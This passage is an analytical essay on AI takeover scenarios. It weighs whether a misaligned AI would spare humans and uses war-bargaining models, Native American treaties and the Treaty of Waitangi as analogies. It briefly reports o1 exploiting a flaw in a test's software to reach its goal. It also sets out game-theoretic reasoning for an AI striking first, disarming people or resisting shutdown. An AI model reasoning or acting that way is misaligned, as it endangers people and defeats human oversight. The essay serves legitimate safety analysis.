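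Escape from an AI looks less promising than escape from other people has been. Forests and mountains protect people because soldiers and loggers need food, roads and tolerable weather. Machines are much less limited by such needs, so an AI could probably follow people anywhere they could live. A colony on Mars would be farther away, but the journey would be easier for machines than for the colonists.

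People might do better on land that an AI had no use for, as the Native communities in Michigan did. This would protect them only if the AI's goals stayed modest. The nickel under Halmahera became a danger to the Hongana Manyawa only when other people found a use for it.

### Several AIs

If there were several powerful AIs, people might find a protector among them or be caught in a war between them. Christiano thinks such a war is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, closer to 50% than to 99%, but he doesn't think the main cause would be an indifferent AI collecting resources. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the resources an AI could get by only a trillionth to a billionth.

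He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow down an AI's industry by something closer to a month than a year. He argues that a month's delay would matter very little to a civilisation that expects to last for billions of years. But in a war between equals, an AI that builds its factories a few days sooner might win and take most of what both were competing for.

Suppose two equally strong AIs are at war, and each would end up with half of the available resources if both took care to keep Earth habitable. If only one takes care, the other ends up with 60%. Each therefore does better by not taking care, whatever the other does. When both reason this way, each still gets half, and people die without either AI gaining anything. Christiano adds that an AI in such a war might also seize people's resources that it would not have bothered to take in peacetime.

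Soares replies that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would face less danger from a war between AIs. But they would lose any protection they might have had from competition between AIs, and would depend entirely on the winner's goals.

Thompson expects competition to help people, because an AI that took too much would drive them to a rival. This works only if people can move and the AIs want what people produce. Native nations were in a similar position when France and Britain both wanted them as allies. In Christiano's war, people are more like the inhabitants of a buffer state, whose land matters more to the rivals than they do. His case seems more likely to apply once machines can do all useful work, because people would then have little to offer either side, while their land and energy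 could still help win a war.

A rule among the AIs could prevent the damage, much as the norm against conquest has helped small countries since 1945. At least one powerful AI would need to want people to survive, or have some other reason to enforce the rule. Christiano estimates that keeping such a rule would set back the AIs' growth by only about a month if they all kept it. An AI that kept it while a rival secretly broke it could lose the war, so each would need some way to check on the others.

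## Agreements when the balance of power is shifting

An agreement can fail even when neither side can cheat secretly and both prefer a deal to a fight. This can happen when one side will soon be strong enough to break the agreement and will gain by doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Many Native nations faced it around 1800, when they could still fight the United States but were growing weaker relative to it every decade. People may also face it as AI improves.

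### Dividing 100 when one side is growing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars happen when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by making a deal, as the settlers and the tribe could. In his example, two parties try to agree on how to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, and the winner takes all of it.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched at first and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both do better with any split of the 100 that gives each between 40 and 60.

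Now one side grows, and the other's chance of winning falls to 0.1. War is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the weaker side and 80 to the stronger. Both now prefer peace if the weaker side gets between 0 and 20. More generally, if q is the weaker side's chance of winning and c is what each side loses by fighting, the weaker side's share x has to satisfy

$$100q - c \;<\; x \;<\; 100q + c$$

Many peaceful deals are possible in each period, but the two ranges don't overlap, so no fixed split can last through both. If the parties agree to take 50 each for good, the stronger one will later get 50 by keeping its word and 80 by going to war. Its threat to fight will then be believable, and the weaker side, which expects to get nothing from a war, can foresee from the start that it will have to give way.

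It may therefore attack while it still has an even chance. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on, so the length of the future matters:

- With two periods to divide, an immediate attack is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to the weaker side. The growing side can prevent it by handing over at least 90 of the first 100, and it gains by doing so because it can take everything in the second period.
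- With three periods, an immediate attack is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. Peace is worth at most 110, made up of the whole first 100 and the 10 that the weaker side could expect from a war over the last two periods. Nothing the growing side can hand over in the first period is enough.

The war leaves both sides worse off. Each expects 140 from it, while an even split in all three periods would have given each 150.

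Fearon's own model has no last period. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the growing side's chance of winning now and later, δ the discount factor, and c the declining side's cost of fighting as a fraction of what there is to divide each period. The declining side attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

With the numbers above (0.5, 0.9 and 0.1), this holds whenever δ is more than about 0.58. Patience makes the declining side more willing to start a war here, whereas it made Thompson's AI gentler towards the people it taxed.

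This can happen even when neither side misunderstands the other or wants war. The declining side in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. Fearon finds some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

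The model treats losing everything in a war the same as getting nothing in peace. A people that could die out would probably see a large difference, and might accept a slow decline rather than face an even chance of destruction.

A growing side can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make matching gains in territory. But concessions can make the problem worse if they hand over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in disputes over sources of power, in wars against rising powers and in surprise attacks.

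### Treaties with Native nations

Land was a concession of this kind. A nation that sold some of its land had more settlers nearby and less to bargain with in the next negotiation. If the model is right, treaty terms should have worsened as the United States grew stronger.

Arthur Spirling, in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), tested this on almost 600 documents signed between 1784 and 1911. He used software to measure how similar their language was, then applied a scaling technique to look for the main way they differed. A single dimension described them well, ranging from mild to harsh terms for the land and resources that tribes had to give up. Spirling checked this interpretation against word use and against treaties that historians already regarded as typically mild or harsh.

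In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary of his work, Spirling explains that the terms of US agreements with tribes turned harsher about fifty years before 1871, as an increasingly powerful country could drive harder bargains with weakening tribes. He found little change in 1871 itself, which historians had suggested as a possible turning point because Congress then took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes.

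In the 1820s, well before the Mexican War and the standing army that Anderson and McChesney blame for the rise in battles, treaties still far outnumbered battles. Anyone who judged relations by the amount of fighting would have missed that the weaker side was already giving up more for the same peace.

Spirling concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. His evidence supports only the narrower claim that the 1871 reform, which changed who negotiated for the United States, made little difference. The reform didn't give the tribes a neutral court with the power to enforce treaties, so we can't tell from it what such a court would have done. The scale also measures only what the treaties required, not whether the government kept its side of them.

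The United States often didn't enforce its treaties with tribes, and sometimes couldn't. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more arrived. A government's promise gives little protection if its own citizens can ignore it. The tribes' consent also became doubtful. According to Plains Humanities, later agreements often rested on fraud and duress, including the one by which the Lakota gave up the Black Hills in 1877.

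Some of the promises still proved valuable. American Indian Magazine's *1871* reports that when Congress stopped making treaties with tribes, it agreed to honour about 368 that it had already ratified. Courts generally resolve unclear wording in these treaties in the tribes' favour, a practice that *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to a Supreme Court decision of 1832. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma, established by nineteenth-century treaties, still existed because Congress had never abolished it.

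### The Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand went further in reviving a broken agreement. In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed Māori possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave Britain a lesser right to govern and promised that the chiefs would keep their authority.

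When the treaty was signed in 1840, Māori outnumbered settlers by dozens to one, but within twenty years settlers were the majority. In the 1860s the colonial government fought several tribes and confiscated more than a million hectares, and in 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity". This fits Fearon's model closely, since the deal suited both sides in 1840 but one side no longer needed it by 1860.

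A century later the treaty regained some legal force. Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints that the Crown had breached the treaty, and in 1985 allowed it to consider breaches dating back to 1840. A 1986 law forbade the Crown to act inconsistently with the treaty's principles when it transferred assets to state-owned companies, and the Court of Appeal enforced that law the following year. Since then governments have paid more than NZ$2 billion in settlements, returned some land and apologised. The Moriori settlement of 2021 came out of the same process.

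Several things made this possible. Māori had survived, and their numbers had recovered from a low of about 42,000 in the 1890s. They had seats in parliament and could organise, as they did in the 1975 march for land rights. They could appeal to a written text, in courts that everyone else in the country relied on. Many other New Zealanders had come to think that the Crown should keep its word.

The Treaty of Waitangi did little to protect Māori land while the land was valuable enough to fight a war over. The treaty was easier to keep once doing so had become cheap. The settlements are a small expense for a rich country and a small fraction of what Māori lost. Parliament could still repeal the laws behind them. In 2025 it voted down a bill to redefine the treaty's principles by 112 votes to 11, so the protection held because most members wanted it to.

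### Property and contracts for AI

In this model, people are still the stronger side, but AI is gaining power. People might attack first by shutting AI down, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike before they did. States might also fight each other over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries that fear a rival will get superintelligence first.

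In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing these incentives by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights without being human. The proposal is for AIs with what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which might escape human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict.

Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner gains by deleting or retraining one with the wrong goals, and the AI can't pursue those goals if it lets this happen. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs:

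| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Christiano's war between two AIs has the same structure.

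More obvious remedies fail in this game. Threatening an AI with punishment doesn't deter it further if it already expects to be shut down. People could promise never to delete it, but keeping the promise would be a continuing burden, so the AI would have reason to doubt them. A contract not to fight also fails, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue.

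Ordinary trades are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by a surprise attack. Fearon argues that repetition can't keep the peace between two gunslingers who each most want to shoot the other in the back, because the victim can't retaliate. Trade avoids this problem because each side gains more by keeping the other alive to trade with.

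Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts. There is less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involves a party that is about to become vastly stronger than the other.

If the parties value the future less than the present, increasing the number of trades isn't always enough for the argument to work, although Salib and Goldstein write that it would be. If each trade is worth only δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000. An AI that traded thousands of times a day could easily have a high enough δ, so this is a condition to check but probably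 not a fatal flaw.

Trust is harder to establish, because even when peaceful trade is the best outcome, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on the trading having no known end. If people expected an AI to need them for another 1,000 trades and then turn on them, peace would be worth 3,000 to them and a surprise attack 5,000, which is Fearon's problem again. The trades could also bring the end closer, since an AI that receives computing power in exchange grows stronger with every deal.

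How long the trading could last depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein think an AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers almost indefinitely, because people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, they expect it to take the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". For the trading to last, the payoff to an attacker would also have to stay at 5,000, but a victorious AI could keep producing things with whatever it had seized. So the proposal looks most useful while AI is dangerous but people still do work that it can't cheaply replace. It might keep the peace during that period, but it can't guarantee peace afterward.

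### The most that people could bargain for

Once people have no useful work to sell, they can offer an indifferent AI only the chance to avoid a fight. The most they can get in return is what the AI would expect to lose by fighting. This is the top of the range in Fearon's model, 100(1 − p) + c, where p is the AI's probability of winning and c is what it loses by fighting whether or not it wins.

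| AI's chance of winning | What it loses by fighting | Most that people can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1.1 |

As the AI becomes more certain to win and would lose less by fighting, this upper limit falls towards zero. Fearon proved that there will still be some deal both sides prefer to war, but it may be a terrible one for humans. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4% of Earth's land. An AI that would give up at most 1.1% of the land to avoid a war would leave room for about a quarter of them. Nothing in the model stops the AI from demanding more a year later, when it would lose even less by fighting.

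An indifferent AI has no reason to share its wealth with people. This weakens the common reply that even a tiny share would be ample if AI made the world vastly richer. The AI would compare what people hold with the resources needed to remove them, and neither amount rises just because the AI has grown rich elsewhere. A lasting chance of defeating the AI would protect people more, because a rich AI would have more to lose. A 0.1% risk of defeat might deter an AI that stood to lose an empire, but it would also give the AI a reason to disarm people as early as it safely could.

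People could also try to keep the AI's losses high. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that, if the AI took over, would automatically destroy resources it wanted. This could raise the limit by at most the value of what people could destroy, and only if the AI believed the system worked.

The limit applies to an AI that decides only by what it stands to lose. New Zealand's government could have kept ignoring the treaty in 1975 and lost very little, but Māori got more from the treaty than they could have won by fighting.

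### What could make a promise hold

A stronger party that deals with many others may keep its word to a weak one to protect its reputation. This works only if the others matter to it and would take a broken promise as a warning to themselves. The United States broke treaties with Native nations for a century, and European governments kept signing treaties with it. Powerful AIs might likewise not take another AI's betrayal of humans as a sign of how it would treat them. A single AI with no equals would not have this reason to keep its word to humans.

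A third party can enforce a deal if it is strong enough to punish whoever breaks the deal and has a reason to do so. One possible reason for an AI is that it expects newer models to overtake it. Such an AI might support a general rule that the strong leave the weak alone, much as working adults support pensions they hope to draw one day. But the newest AI would have to uphold a rule that mostly benefited its predecessors, and it would lack this reason to do so if it expected never to be overtaken.

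Shared institutions protect a weaker party when the stronger one would harm itself by damaging them. If AIs used the same courts and property records as people to settle their own disputes, seizing human property might make every other claim less secure, including the AIs' own. But American courts protected settlers' property well enough while treating Native land as a separate category with weaker rights, and AIs could treat human property the same way. The institutions would be safer for people if human and AI property were hard to separate, for instance because most companies had both human and AI owners.

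The remaining possibility is that the stronger party keeps its promises because it wants to. People sometimes keep promises that nobody could punish them for breaking, as when a daughter carries out her dead father's wishes to her own disadvantage. If training gave an AI such a preference, the AI would have reason to preserve it, as it would any other goal. It wouldn't need to like people or share their values, but it would have to honour promises as people had understood them. The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi show how much that understanding can depend on a single word.

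People would also need to know that the preference was real. An AI that planned to break its word once it was strong enough would have good reason to keep it until then, so a long record of kept promises would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

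## Whether a little care is enough

An AI that cared about people might spare them even if they had nothing to offer and no way to fight back. A little care might be enough, because a superintelligence could presumably keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its resources. Soares's argument about indifference doesn't rule this out, since it assumes an AI that doesn't care at all.

### What sparing people would cost

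An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the light that falls on Earth. The gap would cost it the same share of the Sun's output as the share of the sky that Earth covers when seen from the Sun:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

Here R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The result, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, matches the figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024). At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

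The larger sacrifice in keeping people alive would probably be time. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, expects that an AI would have to slow its industrial growth, either to avoid ruining the environment or to build shelters and move people into them. He thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

A delay would cost an AI some of the distant galaxies that are moving out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out the limits that physics sets on what a spacefaring civilisation could ever observe or affect. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the loss from waiting at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would then cost

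$$\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{1}{5\times10^{9}} \approx 1.7\times10^{-11}$$

or one part in 60 billion. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources.

An AI could also choose a way to keep people alive that uses fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks that protecting Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting the oceans boil while people lived in shelters would take less, and scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to act might therefore choose an option that many people wouldn't regard as survival.

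### How much care would be enough

Let v be the value that an AI places on people's survival and c the cost of sparing them, both as fractions of everything the AI could otherwise achieve. It spares them if

$$v > c$$

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached much the same condition for an agent that cares somewhat about the people in a valley. The difference here is that the AI would give up so little. If it is patient and has no rivals, v would only have to exceed one part in 60 billion.

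However, this is a tiny share of a very large total. Roughly 20 billion galaxies, containing some 10²¹ stars, are still within reach. A month's delay would put about 17 billion of those stars out of reach, or about two for every person alive.

An AI that put a fixed value on each life might not give up that much. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts killing a person as −1 and each star it can use for its own purposes as +1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, which on Ord's figures is the loss from a delay of about 21 minutes. On those numbers, it would not accept a longer delay to avoid killing everyone, although the reader suggests that it would slow its expansion to do so.

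Greenblatt means a different kind of care, in which an AI devotes a small share of its resources to people however rich it becomes. Another reader of the notes objects that weak preferences don't usually work this way. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will spend his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless he also wants variety.

Greenblatt agrees that a weak preference of that kind would not save people, but replies that humans often have the other kind. Even someone who mostly judges actions by their results, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A third reader attributes this to people's trouble with large numbers, which a superintelligence would not share. But a person who refuses the galaxy may understand the numbers and still think it wrong to kill people for gain. An AI with a similar objection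 to killing would accept a month's delay to avoid it, while one that only compared final results might not, even if it slightly preferred a universe with people in it.

### Christiano's case for a little care

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that it would be surprising if an AI gave less than a trillionth of its concern to people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on protecting the environment and on avoiding harm to strangers they hardly care about. He thinks most societies would also spend more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

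He also thinks that preferences form messily in both people and AI systems. An AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it for many reasons, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules them all out. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care, but not one as low as 10%.

Christiano answers the objection that human kindness came from peculiar features of our evolution, such as attachment to babies and the need to trade favours. He replies that AI systems have peculiar origins too, because they learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for treating people well. He sees no reason to think these influences are weaker than the ones that made humans kind.

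The argument shows that anyone confident that an AI would not care about people at all needs a strong defence for that view. But humans are its only example, and nobody knows which of their features matter. Small preferences other than care also matter more when they take few resources to satisfy. As Christiano acknowledges, an AI with a slight wish for people to die could satisfy it just as easily.

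### Yudkowsky's billionaire

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight, the French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's wealth would be $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would have to want to, and being rich hardly makes him more likely to want to.

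Yudkowsky is answering people who think that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He is right to reject their argument, because an AI with a v of zero has no reason to spare Earth, however small c is. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, they wouldn't need the solar system to be large, since people need so little energy.

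Some readers of the essay thought Arnault was a poor example because he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Others replied that he gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a stranger who asks him for $77 still gets nothing. One of them imagined people begging a distant successor of today's models to spare Earth. The AI answers that all the generations of AI in between would then want an Earth too.

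Asking to keep a planet people already live on is a more modest request than asking for a gift. Most people would think robbing a beggar is worse than refusing to give him money. An AI would see such a difference only if it cared who had something first. If it cared only about how much sunlight it ended up with, it would treat a request to keep the planet the same as a request for a gift.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also explains why he doesn't expect AIs to stop at a few gigawatts. In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software, used it to start a new copy of the program and had the copy print the text. Yudkowsky argues that companies reward this kind of persistence because it solves hard problems. If one of their AIs were content with a single solar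 panel, he argues, they would build a more ambitious AI. The test shows that o1 persisted at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all the energy in the solar system.

### Caring about something slightly different

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had about people. They compare this to conservation, where people who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, get rid of mosquitoes that kill children or change parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them first.

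Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he writes in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that the result might be an "optimized" facsimile of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival. The AI might also be satisfied with an imitation that takes few resources. One reader of Greenblatt's notes compares this to wanting a pet and settling for a plush toy.

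Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret that in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that grants everyone's wishes, so humanity ends as soon as somebody wishes for its destruction. Another holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and conclude that very few of the ways an AI might care a little would lead to a wonderful future.

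This argument is stronger about flourishing than about survival, because people stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. Christiano replies that if humans tried to help a weaker species and saw that it hated the help, most people would try something else. He thinks an AI could avoid doing things that people consider as bad as murder without working out exactly what would be best for them. In the same exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

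The line between warping people and killing them depends partly on definitions. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He also counts uploading as death, unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection.

### How people treat animals

Humans are the most powerful species we can observe, and their treatment of animals supports both sides. About a sixth of the world's land lies in nature reserves and other protected areas, far more than a billionth. People have also saved many species whose loss would have made no practical difference they would notice. If an AI cared about people a millionth as much as we care about other species, it would have more than enough reason to keep Earth habitable.

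People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. Most are chickens, and a large share of them spend their lives in crowded sheds. Many people who buy the meat dislike cruelty to animals and would prefer the chickens to have better lives, but they don't care enough to pay the higher price.

Reserves and factory farms both fit the rule that care prevails where it requires little sacrifice. Governments tend to put reserves on high, remote or infertile land, where protecting animals means giving up little else. Better treatment of chickens, however, would raise the price of something people buy every week. The comparison is encouraging if an AI's goals require nothing from people except the space they occupy, and it has plenty of space elsewhere, but much less encouraging if its goals involve using people in ways that conflict with their welfare.

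Care for a species can also be bad for individual animals. Conservationists on the Galápagos Islands shot well over 100,000 goats because the goats were destroying plants that giant tortoises depended on. They gave the goats' lives less weight than the islands' native wildlife. An AI that valued humanity as a species more than individual people might keep only a few thousand people alive.

People's concern for animals shows that an intelligent species can care about weaker ones that could never force it to. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to care. That concern may come largely from the instincts that make people look after children, which an AI doesn't have.

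### When a little care is not enough

The estimate of one part in 60 billion applies to a patient AI that has already won and has no rivals. The cost is far higher in other situations, as some illustrative numbers show:

| Situation | Cost of sparing people, as a share of what the AI could achieve |
|---|---|
| A patient AI accepts a month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion |
| An AI that values next year 5% less than this year accepts a month's delay | About 1 part in 250 |
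| Killing people would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 99.9% | About 1 part in 110 |
| Sparing people in a war would cut an AI's share of all resources from 50% to 40% | 1 part in 5 |

Greenblatt calls care of more than a thousandth large, but a thousandth would fall short in the last three cases.

An impatient AI loses much more by waiting than a patient one because everything it wants comes later. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also be more willing to accept a deal from people and less eager to take over, since it would value the distant rewards less. So impatient AIs may make up a smaller share of the AIs that take over than of AIs in general.

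A patient AI could still be dangerous to people. Bostrom (2003) points out that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades matters very little compared with the risk of never reaching them. He calculates that reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He was writing about humanity's future, but an AI that reasoned in the same way would gladly wait a month to save people, and would also kill them if that made its own success even slightly more certain. On Ord's figures, lowering the risk of total failure by one in a million is worth as much as avoiding 5,000 years of delay.

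This is why a little care would do least for people during the takeover itself, when they could still interfere.

A race between AIs also makes sparing people riskier. In the kind of war that Christiano fears, a month's delay could decide who wins, and an AI that gave people only a billionth of its concern would not accept much risk to get an agreement to slow down.

Competition could also remove the care itself, much as selection can remove helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model. How quickly this happens depends on how much the care slows an AI's growth. If sparing people slowed growth by a billionth in each generation, the AI would take about 700 million generations to fall to half its rivals' size. But if AI industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month would fall to half their size by the end of it. Slight care would therefore be most at risk early, while growth was fast and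 AIs were still competing.

Greenblatt replies that an AI can care about people and still plan for the long run. It could compete as hard as its rivals for as long as necessary, then spend resources on people. This would preserve the AI's care, but it would help people only if they were still alive when the competition ended.

An AI might also care enough and still do nothing. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing a tiny aim that is unrelated to their main work, even if it would take few resources. The managers of a building site may want the sparrows there to survive but give nobody the job of moving the nests. He thinks a superintelligence would probably do better.

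### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt combines these possibilities into an estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives

$$0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.7$$

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this slightly to allow for AIs that care a lot and for AIs that don't want rapid growth.

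The remaining chance accounts for most of his 15% estimate that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds 4% for AIs that want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover, which makes about 25% in total. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.5$$

Half of humanity is an average over very different outcomes, including one in which everybody dies and others in which nearly everybody lives.

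The 85% includes the chance that someone else, such as aliens the AI expects to meet, would compensate it for sparing people. In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that such compensation would give AIs enough reason to keep people alive at about 75%, and the chance that they would care enough without it at only about 35%.

Most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from something other than the AI's own care for people. If that care were the only protection, and still had a 20% chance of not being enough, it would have about a 28% chance of saving people. He also became less optimistic about industrial expansion, putting the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity at 35%.

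One reader of the notes accepts the structure of the argument but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would have any motive to keep people alive. The reader attributes only about 1% to preferences formed in training. If developers had made an AI truly care about people, the reader argues, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Changing the chance of a motive from 85% to 12% lowers the result of the first calculation from 70% to about 10%, and most of humanity would very probably die.

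The reader is right that a takeover would be evidence against successful training, but it would be weaker evidence against slight care than against full alignment. Many people who care about their neighbours would still take power over them if they could. The gap between 1% and 35% comes from a disagreement about how AI preferences form, and neither Greenblatt nor the reader has data that could settle it.

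John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either few deaths or nearly complete extinction. He thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the death rate jumps. He compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

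Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills under 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it leaves nobody or only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

His point about resistance is a serious problem for the idea that slight care would protect people, because an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for them might not tolerate a war with them. The comparison with airliners is less convincing, because an AI that cared a little could decide how many people to save, whereas the number of passengers who survive a crash depends on its force.

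## How close to perfect alignment has to be

Even if developers made an AI care about people, they would still need to know how exact that care had to be. The near-perfect alignment claim is that a superintelligence whose values differed even slightly from ours would cause a catastrophe. Much of the dispute over this claim arises because "slightly" and "catastrophe" are vague. "Slightly" could mean that the AI lacks one human value, or that it gives each value a little too much or too little weight. "Catastrophe" could mean that everyone dies, or that people survive in a future much worse than it could have been.

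### The claim at its strongest

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the best-known case that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He would count a future that doesn't look human as a success, even a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods we can't imagine. But he doesn't expect such a future to appear unless something that shares our values works to create it.

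Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except the wish not to repeat itself might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy but not the facts behind them, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A third might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He also grants that some values could be lost without ruining everything, but thinks that losing any one of several others would.

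Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares getting values almost right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. But a letter with the wrong house number still gets to the right street, and a neighbour may bring it over. The phone number comparison illustrates how a small error could ruin the result, but it gives no reason to think that values are more like phone numbers than like addresses.

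Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could repeat itself endlessly without finding this pointless, because it would lack the standard by which repetition is pointless. He also doubts that every intelligent mind would get bored. Trying new things is useful for finding out what is best, and people want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned this useful habit into an emotion. But a diner who cared only about eating the best dish would stop experimenting once she was fairly sure which it was.

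In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example and add that a missing value matters most in a mind that can get exactly what it wants and can exclude people from the decision. A person who never got bored would do little harm, because other people would limit what he could do. They also warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind. It could have many reasons for acting that way, and some might no longer apply once it had far more options.

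They don't think a superintelligence that lacked only a wish for novelty is a plausible outcome. Engineers skilled enough to give it every other human value could almost certainly stop it from acting before they had finished. So the example shows how much one omission could matter in principle, but is little help in predicting which omissions to expect.

Their other, more important qualification is that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and weight each one correctly, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "a ridiculously doomed endeavor". Developers might instead build an AI that wants to do what people mean. A caterer doesn't need a complete theory of taste if she can ask the guests and wants them to enjoy the meal. The AI would still need the right idea of who the people are and what they are trying to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods are far too crude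 to instil it. They think it's even more important that the AI let people correct any mistakes they find. A small error in its values could then be temporary.

### What happens to things the goal leaves out

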